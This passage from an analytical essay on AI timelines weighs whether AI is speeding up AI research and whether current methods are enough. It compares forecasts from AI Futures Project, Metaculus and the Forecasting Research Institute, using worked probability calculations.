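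The evidence for a speed-up comes mostly from engineering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index of its models' ability contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's index, which relies more on mathematics at the top end. Todd adds that coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

In a July note, METR (2026) gives two possible explanations for why Anthropic's researchers produce eight times as much code as before. Either AI has made coding only moderately faster but extra code is very valuable, or coding has become at least 23 times faster and researchers have moved much of their time to other work because code no longer limits their progress. In the second case, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, producing eight times the code at 23 times the speed would take about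 17% of their week (8/23 of one half). The remaining 83% would give them about 1.7 times as many hours for other work as before. That is useful, but it's far from a tenfold speed-up in thinking of new ideas, unless AI also helps with the thinking.

AI may help somewhat. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This doesn't rule out important contributions made together with people. The two rejected conference papers also suggest that AI can do part of the work, since Claude Opus 4.8 handled almost all of the engineering but misjudged what its experiments showed.

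If breakthroughs normally come once a decade, the effect on the wait would be:

| Speed-up in inventing methods | Average wait | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 26% | 39% |
| 2 times | 5 years | 45% | 63% |
| 3 times | 3.3 years | 59% | 78% |

The lower rows apply only if AI speeds up invention as much as Cotra thinks it speeds up algorithmic research in general. Even if AI doesn't speed up invention, better engineering should shorten the second delay. Much of the work between chain-of-thought prompting and o1 was building tasks, running experiments and fixing training, and AI systems already do a lot of this work. Better engineering would also let researchers test more of the ideas already published.

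### What the forecasts assume

A forecast that takes the missing-methods premise seriously has to combine two cases:

P(AGI by a date) = q × P(by then with current methods) + (1 − q) × P(by then with a new method)

where q is the chance that current methods are enough. Suppose q is 50%, and current methods, if they are enough, have an 80% chance of producing AGI by the end of 2031. Suppose also that a new method would take as long to put to use as chain-of-thought reasoning did, about 2.6 years. That leaves roughly 2.4 years to find it, and at one breakthrough a decade the chance of doing so is 21%. The overall forecast is then about 51%. If AI triples the rate of invention and halves the lag, the chance in the second case rises to 67% and the forecast to about 74%. The effect of AI on invention therefore matters almost as much as whether a new method is needed.

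The best-known forecasts don't report these two cases separately, and they use different milestones. AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now mostly forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher". Roughly, this is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also forecasts AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. For the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, AGI has to outperform professionals in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). On the forecasting site Metaculus, the "first general AI system" also has to assemble a model car, so that forecast depends partly on robotics.

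| Forecast | When made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, with a limit on cost | median 2050 |

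AI Futures Project's forecasts changed a lot within a year. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its software engineers to do so. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead stopped relying only on METR's time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. These forecasts did not require a view on new methods, since an automated coder only has to do engineering.

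The superhuman researcher does require a new method, because it has to replace the people who think of new methods. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) base their new forecast mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. They estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November. They extended several trends, including AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing experiments) and the share of Anthropic's research that it automates, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

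They also ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7. The median date in those runs was February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs also had to match a slower pace in May. In a typical run that they kept, AI's research taste in September 2026 already equalled that of a median human researcher. Nobody has observed this directly, and the agents that wrote the rejected papers showed nothing like it. This level of taste follows from the model's assumption about how AI speeds up research, which may be wrong if most of the acceleration comes from engineering.

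These calculations make little allowance for an unknown obstacle, and the simple trends make none. The full model has a long tail of late dates, but AI Futures Project attributes this partly to slower growth in compute and labour in later years, which are known limits. The headline forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it excludes pauses like those of 2026. Any allowance for a missing method has to come from the forecasters' own judgement, and may partly explain why their range for AI that beats top experts at everything is so wide.

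The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the chance that AGI exists before 2100 at 80%. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that it does. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, half of 80%, and the median date without that assumption would be later. The remaining 20% covers every reason AGI might not arrive this century, including war, regulation and an obstacle that nobody has thought of.

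Metaculus forecasters don't estimate obstacles to AGI separately, and express their doubts by putting more probability on later years. In the spring, they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years*. Alexander's odds for another transformer-sized advance are fairly close, at 25% within three years and 50% within nine.

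Recent results favour the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took six to 18. But Todd's test covers a period in which existing methods kept working. It is weak evidence of how well any of these groups would predict the wait for a method that doesn't exist yet, and the experts' and superforecasters' later dates depend much more on that wait.
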